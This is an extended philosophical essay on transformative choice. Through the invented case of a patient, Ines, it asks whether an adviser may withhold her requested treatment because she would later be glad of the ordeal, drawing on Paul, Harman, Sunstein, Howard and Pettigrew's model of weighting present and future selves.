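Ines has asked for the treatment, and her request does not depend on what she would have wanted under other conditions. She may have asked without knowing what she would miss, and an adviser who thinks so can tell her about it and ask again. Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, observe that hardly anyone who defends substituted judgment as a way of respecting patients' autonomy would apply it to someone who can give or refuse informed consent. Such a patient's voluntary and informed choice takes precedence over anything she would have decided in other circumstances. Her choice needs only the ordinary kind of information to count as informed, and patients are not required to have lived both lives before they may refuse one.

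## What testimony, statistics and imagination can show beforehand

Before Ines decides, she and her adviser can each talk to people who have been through the recovery, find out how many of them are glad of it, and try to picture the two years. Paul thinks none of this would let Ines put a value on the ordeal.

### Mary and the missing value

Paul's argument starts from the standard theory of rational choice. For each option, the chooser assigns each possible outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. An option with a 70 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 30 percent chance of one worth −5 has an expected value of 7 − 1.5, or 5.5. A rational chooser takes the option with the highest total. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) accepts that real people have only rough numbers, but she argues that people who choose a new kind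 of experience because of what they think it will be like don't have even rough ones.

Paul relies on a thought experiment by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learnt everything that science can teach about colour, using only black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue that not all facts are physical. Paul takes no side on that and needs only the point that Mary could not have learnt what seeing red is like while she was in the room.

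Paul then argues that because Mary doesn't know what seeing red is like, she can only guess at the value the experience will have for her, and if she guesses right, it is by luck. She doesn't know whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, and even if she somehow knew that it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how intense the fear would be. Paul thinks that people who have never had a child are in the same position, and by the same reasoning so is Ines.

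Cautious rules for choosing, such as taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help either. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use this rule to choose steak over seafood because she has eaten bad seafood before. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't use this rule to choose between Vegemite and marmalade, because she can't say how bad the worst outcome would be.

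### The mystery box

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply by distinguishing knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. To support this, they use the example of a mystery box, which in the original is a closet at a funfair. Thousands of customers have gone in and all say they greatly valued the experience, so Mary has an excellent reason to go in too.

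The same goes for bad experiences. Few people know what a year in solitary confinement is like, but hardly anyone doubts that it is bad. Behavior can be evidence too. Anyone who watches a dog tear up and down a beach with its tail wagging can tell that it is having a good time, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Dougherty and colleagues also point out that Paul's argument would rule out even rationally accepting a first date. Someone who accepts one has some chance, however small, of becoming a parent as a result, so if she can't put a value on parenthood, she can't rationally accept.

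This is a convincing answer to the claim that nobody can estimate the value of an experience without having had it. Paul herself has said that it can be rational to accept what the customers say in a case like the closet. She thinks the problem arises with experiences that different people value very differently.

Dougherty and colleagues agree that such cases are harder, but they don't think novelty is the reason. If half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each reaction a probability of one half, and whether she should try it depends on how she feels about risk. If she has read only that "many" people love durian and "a minority" find it disgusting, it is much less clear what probabilities she should use. But the same difficulty can arise with familiar things. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste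 out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how confident one should be that the next thing will be toothpaste, although everyone knows what toothpaste is like.

The closet differs from Ines's recovery in a more important way. As far as the story goes, the customers keep the tastes they had, so their reports are good evidence of how Mary would rate the experience by her own tastes. Former patients may have come out of the recovery caring about different things, which would make their reports more like those of Paul's vampires. Dougherty and colleagues correctly treat changes of preference as a separate problem, which can arise without any new kind of experience. But this means the closet example shows only that Ines can learn from other people how she would probably rate the two years after living through them.

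### Similar experiences

Another reply is that most people are much less ignorant than Mary. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that pregnancy and parenthood are not transformative in Paul's sense. She adds that even a woman who can't imagine them can choose rationally by relying on what others say about their value. The objection about younger siblings is hers, and she extends it to people who have watched a close friend become a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar case from babysitting and even from raising a cat.

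Paul answers that someone who minds other people's children learns how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but not what it is like to have a child of her own. Paul's reply about siblings, that the transformation may have come earlier, keeps her definition intact, but it means nobody can tell whether an experience would transform a particular person without looking at that person's history. Ines has never had this injury, but she may have spent six months in plaster as a teenager, or nursed her father after a stroke.

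Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, says that before most new experiences people lack only "exact phenomenal information", which they can get only by having the experience. They usually know a good deal about the rest, including much of how it will feel. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes a related proposal. People who have never had a child can't know everything about what it is like, which would be the gold standard, but they may meet a silver standard by knowing what it is to get by on little sleep and by having seen other parents' joys and difficulties. On this proposal, that is enough for a rational choice.

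Ines can probably meet the silver standard for the hard part of the recovery, since she has been in pain, been bored and had to depend on others before. But the case depends on what she would come to care about on the ward, and her past experience may help her much less with that. So if she imagines the two years by combining experiences she has already had, she may well capture most of the misery and little of what she would later prize.

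### Imagination, good and bad

The philosopher Amy Kind thinks imagination can show people much of what an experience will be like before they have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sees imagination as a skill that some people have more of than others. Someone good at it can start from an evening of babysitting and scale up, step by step, to imagine having a child. On this view, imagining parenthood is harder than imagining babysitting but is the same kind of task. The view is least convincing when a person has no similar experience to start from, as when someone blind from birth wonders what it is like to see.

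The philosopher Nomy Arpaly also denies that there is a barrier in principle, but she has a lower opinion of people's imaginations. People often don't think of the relevant details. Most have never considered, for example, that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. People also overrate their ability to imagine things and then disbelieve those who know better, as when a family won't accept a depressed relative's account of depression.

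Kind's view gives Ines a reason to try to imagine the recovery, and Arpaly's gives her a reason to check what she imagines with someone who remembers going through it. The adviser needs the same check, because an adviser who has treated many patients but never been one may be especially prone to the mistake Arpaly describes.

Villiger's survey article *Transformative Experience* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their own feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This counts against a special barrier to predicting transformative outcomes, though people may be bad at predicting both. Kauppinen's *What's So Great About Experience?* draws on research showing that people greatly overestimate how much major life events will affect their happiness. Kauppinen also argues that a chooser needs to know only how pleasant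 or happy an experience will be, since he thinks nothing else about it matters to its value as an experience.

Villiger also quotes a finding that people with paraplegia, kidney failure, cancer and other serious conditions consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people expect theirs would be in the same condition. If Ines is like the healthy people in these comparisons, she probably expects the two years to be worse than she will later report. The gap may arise because healthy people imagine illness badly, or because patients have come to judge their lives by different standards. Ines has made a mistake only if the first explanation is right. If the second is, she may be right about how the two years would look to someone with her present standards.

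### Choosing by one's own valuation

Paul has another objection that applies even if the evidence is good. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable. Anne learns that people who have children generally end up better off for it, and decides to have one for that reason alone. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre, because Anne has to ignore her own feelings about having a child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul later replied to critics that someone who relies on other people's valuations isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that a choice this personal is authentic only if the chooser assigns the value herself. According to Villiger, she allows an exception where science can predict very accurately how good or bad an experience will be, so a person can authentically refuse heroin without having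 tried it.

Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre about Anne, who has simply changed her mind about what would make her happy. They argue that a choice is a person's own if it aims to satisfy her preferences, wherever she got her evidence. Friedman similarly doubts that someone who badly wants a child chooses inauthentically just because the wish came from reading the data.

A patient's story in The Philosophers' Magazine supports relying on statistics, up to a point. Shortly before turning 15, the writer learnt that their spinal curvature had become much worse, and had to decide with their family whether to have another operation. The doctor gave them success rates and a detailed recovery plan, but the writer could not imagine either future. The writer argues that it would still be "wildly irrational" to ignore a figure showing, say, that 80 percent of those who refused the operation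 died within a few years.

That seems right, but almost any patient, before or after an operation, would count an early death as a bad outcome. Anne's evidence, by contrast, comes from parents, and having children may have given them the preferences by which they now count themselves better off. Dougherty and colleagues conclude that Anne has evidence that her preferences will be satisfied. If parenthood changes people, these must be the preferences she will have as a parent, and satisfying them may not satisfy the ones she has now. Paul's objection is strongest in this form, which no longer depends on what Anne can imagine.

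Who reads the figures also matters for authenticity. If Ines studies them and decides to go through with the recovery, she has made the choice, even if Paul would call it inauthentic. She makes no choice if the adviser studies them and withholds the treatment.

### Which group the numbers describe

If Ines is willing to rely on statistics, she needs to know which ones apply to her. The philosopher Sarah Moss has an account of this kind of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childbirth. Suppose that 50 percent of people who experience childbirth call it miraculous. A pregnant woman can't know that she will find it miraculous, but it seems she can know that there is a 50 percent chance she will. Moss calls this probabilistic knowledge.

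Now suppose that only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural, an injection that numbs the lower body, call childbirth miraculous. The overall figure can still be 50 percent if, for example, a quarter of women decline and about 63 percent of the others call it miraculous. A woman who is going to decline doesn't know that she has a 50 percent chance, because her chance is much lower. More surprisingly, Moss claims that a woman who hasn't decided doesn't know it either, since she can't rule out that she will decline. Moss calls a group like the women who decline an alternative reference class, where a reference class is the group of people that a statistic describes.

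Moss thinks this often happens with transformative experiences. An unidentified trait may separate those who are glad afterward from those who are sorry, so a person may be unable to tell which group she would be in, however much data there is.

Friedman makes a point against Paul that also applies here. One can always say "maybe you are different", and if that were enough to undermine a statistic, nobody could learn anything from statistics. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that a particular swimmer would find being mauled by a shark ecstatic. This is a good reply to a bare "maybe", but it has less force when the person has some reason to think she belongs to a group with a known and very different rate.

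Ines may well be in that position. Suppose that a hospital has surveyed 1,000 former patients and 80 percent are glad of the recovery. Of these 1,000 patients, 100 lived alone and had demanding work to go back to, as Ines does, and only 30 of them are glad. The two figures are consistent because 770 of the other 900 patients, about 86 percent, are glad. An adviser who tells Ines that 80 percent of patients are glad of the recovery is telling the truth but badly misleading her, because the best estimate for her is about 30 percent.

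She might then look for people still more like her. Perhaps five of the 100 were also her age and had exactly her injury, and four of these are glad. That is 80 percent again, but four out of five would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 50 percent or 95 percent. By contrast, if the 100 are a fair sample of such patients, the true rate is unlikely to be more than about nine points from 30 percent. A narrower group resembles Ines more closely but has fewer members, and no formula determines exactly how narrow it should be. With these numbers she should probably stay with the group of 100 and treat the five as a reason to collect more data.

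She should also check who answered. A survey of people who finished the recovery leaves out those who gave up or died, and those who answered could report only on the life they had. Paul makes a similar point about parents. She defines a lucky parent as one for whom having a child was better than staying childless would have been. Nobody lives both lives, so researchers have to compare one group with another.

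In the story, Ines would be glad of the recovery, so she is like the 30, not the 70. Nobody could have known this from the survey, so an adviser who used it to predict that she would be sorry would have reasoned well but been wrong.

### A good forecast and an open question

Suppose the evidence is as good as it could be. Researchers have found 100 people who resemble Ines in every way that matters and went through the recovery, and all of them are glad they did. Another 100 like her had the treatment, and all of them are glad to have been spared. Ines can be practically certain how she would feel on either path. She still wants the treatment now, and she still has to decide how much her later gladness should count against that. Surveying more patients won't help, because she already knows what they would say. The standard theory of choice doesn't help either. As Dougherty and colleagues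 point out, it covers what is rational given a person's current preferences but not how much weight her future ones should have.

The evidence can't show her informed preference either, because each group has lived only one of the two lives. If that preference favors neither life, no evidence could show which one she would have wanted.

An adviser who says that Ines would want the recovery because she would be glad of it afterward assumes both that she would be glad and that this later preference should count for more than her present one. Evidence can support or defeat the first assumption. If only 30 percent of people are glad of the recovery afterward, the adviser's argument fails whichever preference should count for more. But even a figure of 100 percent would not support the second assumption.

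Ines may decide for herself that the forecast matters. If she most wants to be content with her life in five years, the chance that she would be glad of the recovery is relevant to what she wants now, and she should compare it with the corresponding figure for patients who had the treatment. The adviser can help by describing the numbers accurately, for example by telling her that "about 30 in 100 people in your position were glad of the recovery afterward," which she can check and use. It would be wrong to tell her "there is a 30 percent chance that you want the recovery," because she has already said that she wants the treatment.

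## Whether being glad afterwards shows that the ordeal was wanted

Even if every former patient were glad of the recovery, we would still have to ask what their gladness proves. People often treat it as proof enough. Parents who insist on piano lessons say that the child will thank them one day. *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, applies a similar idea to public policy. It recommends steering people toward better choices without removing any options, for example by listing the healthier dishes first on a cafeteria menu, and holds that such a "nudge" should leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

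### Better off, as judged by themselves

On Richard Pettigrew's reading of the test in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards if she had all the relevant evidence, as much time and brainpower as she needed, and no irrational habits of thought. Nobody asks her, so whoever designs the nudge has to work out whether she would assent.

Pettigrew adds that the question must be about the nudge as well as the outcome. Some people would rather choose badly for themselves than choose well because somebody steered them. Such a person may be glad of her larger pension and still object to the nudge that led to it. Similarly, Ines's case stipulates only that she is glad of the two years, not that she is glad the adviser refused to help. Suppose for the sake of argument that she is glad of both.

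The test is also limited to nudges, and withholding the treatment isn't a nudge because it takes away an option. A nudge would be something like describing the recovery first, and more warmly than the treatment. So the test alone can't justify withholding the treatment, whatever Ines would say later. But an adviser who withholds it will still appeal to her later gladness, and that appeal needs an answer.

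How much later gladness proves depends on where it comes from. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) sorts nudges into three kinds. In the easiest kind, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but keeps forgetting, so he is very glad when his doctor starts sending reminders.

In the second kind, people know they have trouble controlling themselves. Ted wishes he had never started smoking. Gruesome pictures on the packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad. Sunstein thinks such cases are common. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70 percent agreed that they had a self-control problem, though most of them agreed only somewhat.

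The third kind is harder because the nudge produces the preference. Thomas is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor stresses what he stands to lose without it, and he goes ahead. If the doctor had stressed what he stood to lose by having it, he would have declined. He would be content either way. Sunstein concedes that people in such cases will agree they are better off whichever way they are nudged.

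Ines, like Thomas, would be content either way, but she knows beforehand what she wants and he doesn't. If she had long wished to stop running from hard things, she might resemble Ted, because her gladness would partly be the satisfaction of a wish she already had. But nothing in her story suggests that she had this wish.

Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, seems closer to Ines's case, because he too starts with a definite preference that the intervention reverses. He likes phoning while he drives until vivid warnings put him off, and afterward he can't imagine why anyone would do it. But Jonathan has learnt how dangerous it is, and he presumably wanted to stay alive all along, whereas Ines would come out of the recovery caring about different things.

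Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test is indeterminate for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. Ines might be happy either way, so giving her the treatment and withholding it both pass the test.

This problem differs from the tie over her informed preference. Everyone can agree on what she would say on each path and still not know which path the test favors, because she would approve of whatever the adviser does.

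The test still rules some things out. Sunstein's example is Gretchen, who happily eats rich food until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and then happily eats salad. If she had disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed the test. Likewise, if the recovery brought Ines nothing she came to value, withholding the treatment would fail it. But the test is easy to pass. Sunstein cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, as a reason not to take too much comfort from approval that an intervention has produced.

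### "I'll be glad I did it"

People reason in the same way about their own choices. In Pettigrew's example, someone is on the sofa with tea and a good book on a cold winter's night. He would rather stay there, but he goes for a run because he knows he'll be glad he did. This seems sensible enough.

Pettigrew contrasts the run with the story of Deborah, which he adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has decided to have a baby and could try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus that would very probably cause a child conceived now to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. In three months the virus and the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love that child and wouldn't exchange them for the healthier one she might have had. So she will be glad she conceived now, but that is clearly a bad reason to do so.

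In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) asks what goes wrong in cases like Deborah's. Some bad cases are easy to explain. Someone might take a drug that ruins her life and makes her delighted about it, or an explorer might come home pleased because misleading evidence has convinced her that she has made a great discovery. Neither person's gladness is worth much. But Deborah's gladness would be reasonable and based on accurate information, so Harman needs another explanation.

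She identifies a principle that would justify the reasoning if it were true. Under this principle, if a person reasonably expects that they will later reasonably prefer an outcome, and that they will be in no worse position to know or judge by then, they should prefer that outcome now.

The comparable principle for beliefs is fairly attractive. If a detective can foresee that tomorrow, with more evidence, she will reasonably believe the gardener did it, she might as well believe it today. This is because beliefs all aim at the truth, and who did it won't change overnight. Harman argues that what it is reasonable to prefer does change, because it depends partly on whom one loves and what one's character has become. Deborah doesn't yet love the child she would conceive now. Once she does, she will have a reason to be glad that the child exists, but she doesn't have that reason yet.

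Harman argues that it can be unreasonable to want a terrible, life-changing experience later this year, even if the lessons and traits one would gain from it would make it reasonable afterwards to prefer that it had happened.

Robert Adams reached a similar point in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (1979) while asking whether people can complain to God about the evils in their past. He starts from Leibniz, who thought that if God had given you more strength to resist temptation, you would not have been you. Leibniz held that any difference in events makes a different world and that each person belongs to only one world. It seems to follow that every evil that ever happened benefits anyone who is glad to exist.

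The idea is persuasive even if one doesn't go as far as Leibniz. Adams's example is Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. She could have been the same person, in the ordinary sense, without the illness. But the work and relationships of her adult life all grew out of it, and a life with sight and hearing, even a better one, would have contained very little of what she loved. So she could reasonably be glad of the life she had. It doesn't follow that it would have been reasonable to choose the illness for her, or to refuse a cure if doctors had had one.

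Keller's case is closer to Ines's than Deborah's is. Deborah's choice determines which child will exist, while Keller's illness, like Ines's injury, shaped the life of someone who already existed. But Keller fell ill too young to have an opinion about it, whereas an appeal to Ines's later gladness has to override the opinion she has.

A defender of the adviser may reply that if choosing the affliction would have been wrong, the later gladness must be a kind of mistake, perhaps a pretence. Harman rejects this, because a woman who became a mother at fourteen may admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish her child away.

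A person can love their actual life without being glad of everything that shaped it. Harman notes that parents can love their child and still wish the child had never gone through a terrible ordeal, even one that partly formed the child's character. People can evidently feel the same way about their own lives. Dax Cowart was glad to be alive and still thought the treatment that saved him had put him through too much.

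### Where the inference breaks

The adviser's reasoning relies on three claims, each inferred from the one before. The first is that once Ines has been through the two years, it will be reasonable for her to prefer that they happened. The second is that it is reasonable for her to prefer, today, that they happen. The third is that she does want them to happen, or would if she thought about it properly. Harman's argument shows that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if it did, the third wouldn't follow from the second, since people often fail to want what it would be reasonable for them to want.

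Ines will be glad on either path, but it doesn't follow that she can't go wrong. Harman shows this with the case of a fourteen-year-old who is wondering whether to have a baby. The girl will be glad if she does and glad if she waits, but only waiting is reasonable.

The other is to choose the path that would make Ines more glad. Harman's counterexample is a woman with four children who can only just hold her work and family together. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. But she would be passionately glad of the child once it was born, and only mildly glad to have been prudent if she decided against it, because love stirs people more than prudence does. Ines's gladness might be lopsided in the same way, since people grow attached to those they suffer alongside but rarely to having been spared two years of pain.

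A further distortion can occur even if a person's values don't change. Harman discusses a case of Derek Parfit's in which a patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday he prefers the Sunday operation. On Sunday morning he wakes up unable to remember whether Saturday's operation took place, and he hopes that it did, because then the pain is over. Most people care much less about pain once it is behind them. So if an adviser waits until the two years are over to ask Ines about them, their pain will matter least to her. If the adviser asks beforehand, she will give the pain something closer to its full weight.

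### When gladness is good evidence

None of this makes the runner foolish. Harman's own example is an evening when she decided to work on a paper rather than go to a film because she would be glad of it the next day. She thinks this was good reasoning. Working would be better for her, which is both why she should do it and why she would be glad. A barometer predicts storms similarly, since falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the bad weather. Deborah's gladness, by contrast, would come from her love for the child, and she would feel it whether or not conceiving now had been a good idea.

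Harman therefore treats "I'll be glad I did it" as a real reason, but one that further facts can cancel. It loses its force if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Ines's gladness would probably come from attachments she formed on the ward and from no longer seeing herself in the woman who put work first, so an adviser who knows her story can't rely on that reason. An adviser who knew only that former patients tend to be glad, but not why, might be reasoning well and be unlucky.

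A practical check is therefore to ask former patients exactly what they are glad of. Some may say that their knee is steadier than the treatment would have left it. Ines already wants a steady knee, so she learns something from them about how to get what she wants. Others may say that they are glad of the friends they made. If Ines doesn't much want new friends now, she learns from them what she would come to want.

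The runner passes this check easily. After the run he will be pleased that he is fitter and has slept well, and he cared about both while he was on the sofa. His gladness is some evidence that, in a sense, he wanted to run all along, or at least wanted what running would bring. If he had stayed in, he would probably have been a little sorry the next morning.

### Being glad of what someone else decided

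Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, applies the question to people who decide for someone else, which is the adviser's position. She tells a story from the American journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown of the Fratellini family, who explained on French television why good young clowns had become so scarce. When he was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, since his own father had presumably done the same to him, but he was still not justified in breaking the boy's legs.

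Howard is stricter than Harman. She holds that a person's future gladness alone never justifies a decision made on their behalf, even where attachment plays no part. It also matters how the person would have felt about the opposite decision. Someone may be glad she spent the evening working on a paper, but she might have been just as glad to have spent it with an old friend. In Howard's view, gladness helps to justify a decision when the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative.

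Howard's rule is better for an adviser because it makes the adviser look at both paths, while an enthusiast for hardship will tend to look at only one. Neither course for Ines satisfies the rule, so the adviser has to decide on other grounds. Howard stresses that this result doesn't make both courses acceptable.

The clown's case also raises the problem of adaptive preferences, which people form, without noticing, to fit the options left to them. An example is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Howard argues that the father can't tell whether his son's gladness would be a real love of clowning or a way of putting up with having few other choices, because breaking the legs was meant to leave him few others. Ines's new values might have a similar origin. If she came to prize a slower life during two years in which she couldn't have lived a faster one,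 an adviser should hesitate before calling this a discovery. The claim that it was a discovery would be more convincing if she still preferred the slower life after she could go back to work.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and objectionable from another. After a transformative experience, what someone has adapted to wanting may be better for her, as she now is, than what she would have wanted otherwise. Judged from before the experience, though, she might have been better off with a different transformation that didn't involve adapting to less. Terlazzo claims that this holds on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

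Once Ines has recovered, a friend would be doing her a disservice by pushing her back into her old working hours because they thought her new tastes were only an adaptation. It doesn't follow that the adviser helped her by sending her through the ordeal, or should send the next patient through it.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) reports that the philosopher Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring and thinks something else explains whatever is wrong in such cases. That seems plausible in the clown case, since one can object to breaking a child's legs without any theory about his later tastes. If Dorsey is right, Ines's gladness is not suspect merely because she adapted. But Harman's point holds even if her gladness is perfectly healthy, because being glad after the ordeal doesn't show that she had reason to want it beforehand.

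### Asking before and after

If the trouble comes from asking people only afterward, the obvious fix is to ask them beforehand as well. Pettigrew supports this with a case he calls Happy Parent. A man prefers to stay childless for the sake of his friends, his volunteering and the causes he gives money to. He has talked to enough parents to know that if he adopted a child, he would soon prefer being a parent. The government nudges him into adopting, and he is delighted. The nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, but it seems illegitimate because the government steered him toward something he didn't want and changed what he wants in the process. The nudge would fail a test that also required his approval beforehand.

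For Ines, the repair seems to work even better. The original test allowed both giving and withholding the treatment. The repaired test allows only giving it, because she asks for it now and would be glad of it later, and she objects now to its being withheld.

But this depends on what she has to know when she answers the first question. Pettigrew has the person answer under idealised conditions, with all the relevant evidence. If that means ordinary information about risks, costs and other patients' experiences, Ines presumably still asks for the treatment. If it means knowing what both lives are like, the question is about her informed preference, and she may have no answer. An adviser who wants a definite result has to settle for ordinary information. Even with that, Thomas, who can't decide about his operation, may have no answer beforehand.

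Asking people both before and afterward can also give the wrong result. In Unhappy Parent, a case Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Krister Bykvist, a man greatly values the prospect of being a parent and values remaining child-free almost as much. If he stays child-free, he will keep these values. If he becomes a parent, he will value his life fairly little and the child-free alternative even less. He prefers parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, so a nudge toward it would match his preference each time. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay child-free, with slight regret but a life he values highly.

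The same thing can happen with hardship. Marek, also fictional, has the same injury and options as Ines. He expects a very good life after the treatment and a slightly better one after the recovery, because he admires people who get through things unaided. If he takes the treatment, he will still think this, and he will enjoy his life but sometimes wish he had been braver. If he goes through the recovery, the two years will wear him down until few things matter much to him. He will think poorly of his life, but even worse of the life he would have had with the treatment. He will therefore still be glad that he refused it, in the sense that he prefers what happened.

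| Test | The recovery for Ines | The treatment for Ines | The recovery for Marek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the person be glad of it afterward? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the person favor it both before and after? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the person be glad of it, and regret the alternative? | No | No | Yes |

Marek's recovery passes all three tests, including Howard's, even though it is the worst outcome in the table. The tests depend only on which of two lives a person prefers, so they miss a change that makes him value both lives less but leaves their order the same. A person can therefore have wanted an ordeal at the time and be glad of it now, even if it has badly damaged him.

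One objection is that Marek's low opinion of his life need not mean that the life is bad. A restaurant critic whose palate improves may give lower marks to every meal, including the ones she still enjoys. If Marek has only become a harsher judge, he has lost nothing. The case is a counterexample only if he cares less, enjoys less and has less to get up for. An adviser would have to look for signs of that, because they couldn't tell from his preferences.

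Another worry is that advisers will take the example as a reason to overrule people like Marek. They shouldn't, because he has chosen the recovery, and leaving him to it doesn't depend on predicting that he will be glad. An adviser who used that prediction to talk him into the recovery would have a much weaker justification.

Pettigrew keeps the two questions, but he wants people to answer them using a weighted average of the values they hold over their whole lives. That average would take account of how far Marek's values had fallen.

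## Weighing the earlier self against the later self

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, writes that he struggled for more than ten years over whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and come to care about different things, and he thought the same might happen to him. So he asked whether he should decide by his current values, the ones he would have as a parent, or some combination. He settled on a combination and worked out how to calculate it. If his method works, an adviser doesn't have to choose between Ines's request and her later gladness, because both count towards one total.

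### Adding up the selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew thinks of himself as a collective of selves who exist at different times and value different things. The present self decides for all of them, much as the head of an activist group decides for members who disagree.

Each self has a local utility for a whole life, which is a number for how much that self values that life from beginning to end. A woman of thirty can give a number to a life in which she retrains at fifty, and at sixty she may give the same life a different number. The chooser gives each self a weight, and the weights add up to 1. She multiplies each self's number by its weight and adds up the results to get the life's global utility. For a life L with n selves in it, this is

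G(L) = w₁U₁(L) + w₂U₂(L) + … + wₙUₙ(L),

where the w's are the weights and the U's are the local utilities. She should choose the option with the highest total. If she isn't sure which life an option would lead to, she multiplies each total by its probability, as in the standard theory.

She uses only her present beliefs to set those probabilities. Pettigrew argues that all her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if she relies on the best evidence she has. But a self can complain if she ignores its values.

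Pettigrew tries the method on the two parent cases, the man who would come to love a life he doesn't now want and the man whom parenthood would wear down.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, now | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Happy Parent, after not adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Unhappy Parent, now | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |
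| Unhappy Parent, after not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Suppose each man gives his present self three times the weight of his future self. For Happy Parent, life as a parent comes to ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and the child-free life comes to 12, because he values it at 12 throughout. For Unhappy Parent, life as a parent comes to ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and the child-free life comes to 120. So Happy Parent should adopt and Unhappy Parent shouldn't, although each now prefers the opposite.

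The exact weights hardly matter in either case. For Happy Parent, parenthood has the higher total unless he gives his present self more than about 97 percent of the weight. For Unhappy Parent, parenthood has the higher total only if he gives his present self more than about 93 percent.

The verdict on Unhappy Parent seems right, and it carries over to Marek, who had the same pattern of preferences about his recovery. The verdict on Happy Parent is harder to accept. The government's nudge towards adoption had seemed wrong, but Pettigrew's revised test makes it legitimate as long as the man's totals favour it both before and after. That result depends almost entirely on the 128. Any experience that makes people extremely enthusiastic about the life it leads to will score highly in this sum, whether or not they had any reason to want it beforehand.

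### Which weights a person may give

Pettigrew requires a chooser to give each of her selves at least some weight, because the chooser acts for the whole person. She can make an exception for a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. If she once valued eating meat and now thinks it deeply wrong, she can give that past self no weight.

She can also be obliged to give more weight to a past self whose sacrifice now benefits her, or to future selves on whom a decision falls especially heavily. Withholding or accepting treatment for a serious injury is presumably such a decision.

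Beyond this, she has a good deal of freedom. She may favour the selves in whom she recognises herself, as people may favour friends and family over strangers, or she may divide the weight as equally as she can. So Ines can't ignore the woman she would be after the recovery unless that woman's values appal her, but she may give that woman little weight because she finds her alien.

Weighting selves "as equally as possible" still requires someone to decide how many selves there are. Suppose Ines counts one self for each year of her adult life from 18 to 78. If she is 28, she has lived ten of these sixty years, so her earlier selves get a sixth of the weight. If she is 58, they get two thirds. The same rule can therefore lead to opposite decisions for two patients who differ only in age.

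The method also assumes that the lives being compared contain the same number of selves, and Pettigrew admits that it is doubtful when they don't. Suppose a life has two selves who both value it at 12. Adding a third, who is content with the life but values it at 10, lowers the average to about 11.3, yet it would be odd to conclude that the extra years made the life worse. This problem doesn't affect Ines if both courses leave her with the same number of years, but it would affect a patient whose treatment might shorten her life.

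### The numbers for Ines

The table gives Ines invented numbers that fit her story.

| | Being spared | The ordeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ines now | 12 | 4 |
| Ines after the ordeal | 6 | 16 |
| Ines after being spared | 12 | 4 |

If the earlier self gets weight w and the later self gets 1 − w, the ordeal totals 4w + 16(1 − w) = 16 − 12w. Being spared totals 12 whatever w is, because both selves in that life value it at 12. The ordeal therefore has the higher total only if w is below ⅓.

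With the three-to-one weights from the parent cases, the ordeal scores 7, well below the treatment. With equal weights it scores 10, still below the treatment. If Ines gives her present self only a quarter of the weight, it scores 13, above the treatment. If every adult year counts equally, the ordeal scores 14 for the 28-year-old and 8 for the 58-year-old.

To work out how good it would be for Ines to have the treatment, the method uses only the values given by the selves who exist in the life in which she has it. The Ines who gives being spared a value of 6 has been through the ordeal, so she doesn't exist in that life and the method leaves out her 6. It does count the 16 she gives the life with the ordeal, because she exists in that one.

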